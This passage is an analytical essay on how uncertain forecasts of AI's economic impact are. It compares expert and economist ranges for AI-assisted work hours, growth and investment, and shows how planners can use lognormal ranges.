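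The central forecast is uncertain too. The panelists saw a starting figure of 2% for September 2024, but the survey's researchers later revised their estimates, and Murphy and colleagues now use 4.1%. If the experts were forecasting a level, their forecast is still 18%. If they were forecasting growth, they expected a ninefold rise, which from 4.1% would give 37%. The level looks like the better reading, because if the growth from 4.1% to 6.3% continued at the same pace, the figure would reach roughly 20% by the end of 2030.

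The panel's forecasts for nearer dates had the same problem. Its medians were 4% for 2025 and 8% for 2027, according to *Share of US work hours assisted by AI in 2030?*, a page on Manifold, a site where people bet play money. A smooth path between the two would have reached about 5% by spring 2026, when the survey found 6.3%. The forecast level was too low, but the experts also expected faster growth than occurred, with a doubling from 2% to 4%, so the two errors partly cancelled out.

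A forecast's accuracy also depends on what it measures. The St. Louis Fed found that 45% of workers used AI for their jobs by May 2026, up from 33% in August 2024, but most used it for a small part of their work. Only 40% of occupations, and fewer than 3% of tasks, had at least half of workers using AI. A forecast of 45% adoption could be exactly right as a share of workers but seven times too high as a share of work hours.

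### Adoption times gain per use

AI's effect on the economy depends on how much people use it and how much each use helps. A forecaster has to estimate both and multiply them. If the errors in the two estimates are independent, their squared spreads add, as the squared errors did in the formula for technology costs.

If the spread is 1.2 for adoption and 0.7 for the gain per use, the combined spread is √(1.2² + 0.7²) = 1.39. The 0.7 is an assumption, equivalent to a typical miss of a factor of two, because nobody has kept a record of such forecasts. The factor for an 80% range rises from 4.65 for adoption alone to 5.9 for the two combined.

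The total is well below 1.9, the sum of the two spreads, because one error will often offset the other. Adoption accounts for three-quarters of the squared error, so measuring adoption first is more useful. Halving its spread to 0.6 would cut the total to 0.92, while halving the other spread would cut it only to 1.25.

In the survey data, workers estimated that by the second quarter of 2026 AI was saving 2.2% of all work hours, about a third of the hours it assisted. As a rough example, if AI assists 18% of hours in 2030 and still saves a third of them, it will save 6% of all work hours. With a factor of 5.9 on the odds scale and no correction for bias, the 80% range is 1% to 27%. Converting saved hours into output adds its own error. If that error also has a spread of 0.7, the total spread becomes 1.56 and the factor becomes 7.3.

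Errors in adoption and gain are probably not independent. Correlation measures how consistently two errors go in the same direction, from −1 (always opposite) to 1 (always together). It adds 2 × correlation × 1.2 × 0.7 to the sum of squares.

| Correlation | Total spread | Factor for an 80% range |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 1.04 | 3.8 |
| 0 | 1.39 | 5.9 |
| 0.5 | 1.66 | 8.4 |
| 1 | 1.90 | 11.4 |

A positive correlation between adoption and the gain from each use is plausible, because better models than expected would raise both. The correlation could instead be negative if people start with the tasks where AI helps most, so that wider use adds tasks where it helps less. In the survey, time saved fell from 39% to 35% of assisted hours as use spread, which hints at a negative correlation, but the change is small and based on workers' own estimates. Over several years, the quality of the models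 seems likely to matter more than this effect, so a range that assumes independence would be too narrow.

### The ranges that experts give

For comparison, we can convert experts' own ranges into standard deviations by dividing the distance between the quartiles, on the log or log-odds scale, by 1.35. This works because the middle half of a bell curve is 1.35 standard deviations wide.

The typical LEAP expert put the middle half of outcomes for work hours between 9% and 28%. Murphy and colleagues also pooled the experts by averaging their probability distributions, which adds disagreement between experts to each expert's own uncertainty. The middle half of the pooled distribution runs from 7.3% to 34.6%, and about half of the distribution's variation comes from disagreement. The table covers several of the panel's forecasts, and its valuation figures come from Forecasting Research Institute's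 *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*.

| Forecast | Middle half of outcomes | Implied spread |
|---|---|---|
| US work hours assisted by AI, 2030 (typical expert) | 9% to 28% | 1.0 |
| US work hours assisted by AI, 2030 (pooled) | 7.3% to 34.6% | 1.4 |
| Driverless share of US ride-hailing trips, 2027 (pooled) | 2.7% to 20.1% | 1.6 |
| Driverless share of US ride-hailing trips, 2030 (pooled) | 6.9% to 46.2% | 1.8 |
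| AI-discovered drugs' share of new-drug sales, 2030 (pooled) | 2.4% to 15.7% | 1.5 |
| AI-discovered drugs' share of new-drug sales, 2040 (pooled) | 8.4% to 53.8% | 1.9 |
| World private investment in AI, 2030 (typical expert) | $175 billion to $400 billion | 0.6 |
| Top AI companies' value per employee, 2026 (typical expert) | $13 million to $21 million | 0.4 |

The panel is at least as uncertain about adoption as the drug record suggests it should be. A spread of 1.2 around 18%, without a bias correction, would put the middle half at 9% to 33%, close to the pooled answer. But Murphy and colleagues point out that pooling well-calibrated forecasts by averaging them this way can produce a badly calibrated one.

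The ranges for dollar amounts are much narrower. The median forecast for private investment was $260 billion, twice the 2024 figure. With a spread of 1.2, the middle half would run from $116 billion to $584 billion, and the chance of investment falling below its 2024 level would be more than one in four. Experts had some reason to be more confident than that, since they had past investment figures to work from. But people's ranges are often too narrow, as they were for AI revenue in the 2025 survey and for small-business owners' forecasts of their own sales.

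Ajeya Cotra's revenue forecast for December 2026 was more cautious. She gave a 60% chance that revenue would be between $60 billion and $300 billion, which implies a spread of about 0.96. That is much wider than the panel's spread for investment, though she was forecasting only about a fifth as far ahead. By the autumn, OpenAI and Anthropic alone were at about $130 billion by their own counting, well inside her range.

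The panel's forecasts of AI capabilities have tended to be too low. In late 2025, the median expert predicted that the best score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of hard programming problems, would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed, five years earlier than predicted. Earlier in 2025, the median forecast for the FrontierMath score at the end of the year was 31%, with a middle 50% range of 23% to 41%. The actual score, 40.7%, was just inside that range.

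Nearly all of the above concerns the next few years. In spring 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked the panel when AI would outperform the top tenth of professionals at almost every non-physical task, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. Assuming this happens before 2100, the median expert's forecast was 2050, with a 25% chance that it happens before 2039 and a 25% chance that it happens after 2065. A forecast of AI's impact in 2045 therefore has to cover both a world with such systems and a world without them, and a single curve fitted to drug launches describes both poorly.

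### Economists' ranges for growth

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed ranges for economic impact. Between October 2025 and February 2026, the researchers surveyed economists, AI industry and policy professionals, superforecasters and the public, in a survey that took eight hours on average. The final sample included 69 economists, whose answers the researchers reweighted because Europeans and junior researchers were overrepresented.

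Respondents forecast average US economic growth over the five years to 2030, first taking everything into account and then assuming "rapid" progress, in which AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030. Economists gave that scenario a 14% chance.

The median forecast was growth of 2.5% a year overall, with a pooled 80% range of 0.73% to 4.56%. With rapid AI progress, the median was 3.3% and the range was 1.21% to 6.42%, with the top of the range rising to 8.43% for the late 2040s. The researchers capped growth at 10% when pooling, so these ranges understate how extreme some answers were, particularly among the AI professionals.

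Those ranges cover recessions, trade wars and everything else that affects growth, whereas the launch-style calculation covers only AI, so the two can be compared only roughly. Eight of the nine official and private forecasts that Karger and colleagues collected put growth at 1.9% to 2.1%. If AI accounts for the whole difference between 2.0% and the economists' 2.5%, which is a generous assumption, it adds 0.5 points. Dividing and multiplying that by 5.9 gives 0.08 to 3.0 points, so growth would be between 2.1% and 5.0%. The top of that range is a little above the economists' 4.56%, even though their range also covers surprises unrelated to AI.

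Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports that forecasters on the LEAP panel expected rapid AI progress to double growth in advanced economies. The economists expected it to raise growth by about a third.

Even if we knew how capable AI would become, its economic impact would still be uncertain. When Karger and colleagues broke down the disagreement over the long run, most of it was about what very capable AI would do to the economy, not about whether it would arrive. Economists put a 61% chance on moderate or rapid AI progress by 2030 and still forecast economic growth close to its recent rate, most often because they expected new technology to spread slowly and unevenly. Cunningham (2025), whose *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* collects the published estimates, has argued the opposite, that people mostly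 disagree about capabilities. If Karger and colleagues are right, a forecaster who sees AI improve as expected should narrow their range for its impact only a little.

### Acemoglu, Goldman Sachs and the gap between them

Published estimates of AI's effect on growth differ widely. In the summary by Karger and colleagues, Daron Acemoglu thinks most of the tasks now exposed to AI are low in value or hard to automate reliably, and finds a productivity gain of only 0.07 percentage points a year. Filippucci, Gal and Schief find 0.25 to 0.6 points, and Aghion and Bunel 0.5 to 1.3. Cunningham's table adds a 2023 Goldman Sachs estimate of 1.5 points and one of 2.8 from Baily, Brynjolfsson and Korinek. Penn Wharton Budget Model's *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025) projects that AI will make the economy 1.5% larger by 2035, or about 0.15 points a year over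 ten years.

| Estimate | Added growth, points a year | Larger economy after ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | 0.07 | 0.7% |
| Penn Wharton Budget Model | 0.15 | 1.5% |
| Filippucci and colleagues | 0.25 to 0.6 | 2.5% to 6% |
| Aghion and Bunel | 0.5 to 1.3 | 5% to 14% |
| Goldman Sachs | 1.5 | 16% |
| Baily and colleagues | 2.8 | 32% |

Goldman's figure is 21 times Acemoglu's, and the top of an 80% range with a spread of 1.2 is about 22 times its bottom. A forecaster who expected about 0.32 points a year, and whose forecasts were as unreliable as those of the Austrian drug companies, would therefore need an 80% range from roughly Acemoglu's number to Goldman's.

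If we take the middle of each range on a log scale, the six estimates centre on about 0.5 points a year and have a spread of 1.4, the same as the total for adoption times gain. The match is partly luck, since a different six would give a different answer. AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026) cites forecasts that add from 0.1% to 30% a year, and including one estimate of 30 points would raise the spread to 2.0.

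Disagreement between forecasters can understate the uncertainty, as it did for mobile subscribers in 1995. For AI, it may exaggerate the uncertainty, because the estimates measure different things. Some cover only productivity and others cover all growth. The gains Aghion and Bunel estimate are temporary unless AI also automates the production of new ideas. Acemoglu estimated the effect of AI much like today's, while the largest estimates depend on machines being able to do nearly any job.

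### Which assumption matters most

The next table changes one assumption at a time, again for a forecast of 100. The last three rows use Farmer and Lafond's formula to extend a three-year trend in AI revenue, which is closer to forecasting an established AI company. The logs of the yearly growth rates of OpenAI and Anthropic's combined revenue since 2024 have a standard deviation of about 0.4, though three numbers are barely enough to estimate it.

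| What changes | Median ratio | Spread | 80% range | Top ÷ bottom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (Austrian drugs) | 1.33 | 1.2 | 16 to 350 | 22 |
| No bias | 1 | 1.2 | 22 to 465 | 22 |
| Forecasts too low, as for AI revenue in 2025 | 0.53 | 1.2 | 41 to 880 | 22 |
| Smaller spread | 1.33 | 0.5 | 40 to 143 | 3.6 |
| Larger spread | 1.33 | 1.5 | 11 to 510 | 47 |
| Trend extended one year | 1 | 0.46 | 55 to 180 | 3.3 |
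| Trend extended three years | 1 | 0.98 | 29 to 350 | 12 |
| Trend extended five years | 1 | 1.46 | 15 to 650 | 42 |

The spread affects the width of the range most, and the horizon matters because it changes the spread. The ratio of the top of the range to the bottom is 13 times as large for a forecast five years ahead as for one a single year ahead. At a long horizon, a forecast based on three years of AI revenue has a range about as wide as a forecast for a drug that has not yet been sold.

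A change in the assumed bias moves both ends of the range by the same factor. Replacing the drug companies' 1.33 with the 0.53 from the 2025 revenue forecast multiplies both by 2.5. For a planner who cares mostly about the top of the range, this matters as much as raising the spread from 0.5 to 1.2.

It is also hardest to tell from the evidence whether to raise or lower a forecast. Going by the Austrian record, a forecast should be cut by a quarter. But Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compares forecasts with 18 months of AI progress and finds that superforecasters and the public underestimated it most, AI experts underestimated it less, and only the heads of AI companies slightly overestimated it. Those forecasts were about capabilities, and adoption may not follow the same pattern, but the result is still a good reason not to apply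 the drug companies' correction to AI automatically. A ratio of 1, meaning no correction, is probably the safest choice for now.

A forecast should also allow for uncertainty about the spread itself. Suppose the spread is equally likely to be 0.5 or 1.5. The 80% range is then almost the same as for a spread of 1.0, a factor of 3.6 either way. But the 95% range widens from a factor of 7 to about 12, because all the extreme outcomes come from the case where the spread is 1.5. Uncertainty about the spread therefore matters much more when preparing for extremes than in ordinary planning.

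### What a planner can do with such a range

Given a range of 16 to 350, how much to build depends on the cost of being wrong in each direction. If having one unit too few costs three times as much as having one too many, the cheapest plan on average is to build enough for 75% of outcomes. With the Austrian numbers and a forecast of 100, that is about 169 units. It is 75 units if the two mistakes cost the same, and 33 if an idle unit costs three times as much as a missing one. Sensible planners with the same forecast could therefore differ by a factor of five in how much they build.

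Building in stages helps when early data arrive quickly. In the Dutch drug study, ten months of sales data cut the spread by at least two-thirds, so a company that starts with 33 units and decides on the rest a year later would face a much narrower range. Staging raises building costs or loses sales, so it is worthwhile only if those losses are smaller than the cost of a large mistake. Data centres and power lines take years to build, so their planners benefit less from waiting.

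Some decisions depend only on whether AI passes a threshold. For example, a training scheme might be worth its cost only if AI assists at least 30% of work hours by 2030. The chance of that is about one in five under the odds-scale range around 18%, and the typical expert on the panel would put it at slightly less than one in four.

The range should apply to the change AI causes, not to the whole quantity. Economists in the Karger survey expected 61.0% of American adults to be working or looking for work at the start of 2030, compared with 61.5% if AI progressed slowly. The half-point gap, about 1.4 million people, is a rough measure of AI's effect. Dividing and multiplying it by 5.9 gives a range of 230,000 to 8 million people. Applying the same factor to the 61% itself would give an absurd range of about 10% to 360%.

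A lognormal with these numbers has an average outcome about 1.5 times the forecast, because a few enormous successes pull it up. That average is probably too high, since the largest Austrian successes were smaller than the curve predicts. Planners should therefore budget from a point on the range, such as the median or the 75th percentile, instead of the average.

For a company borrowing against a single AI product, the bottom of the range matters most. If the company forecasts $10 billion of revenue and the drug record applies, it has a one-in-ten chance of taking in less than $1.6 billion. Its lenders will want to know whether it could still pay the interest.
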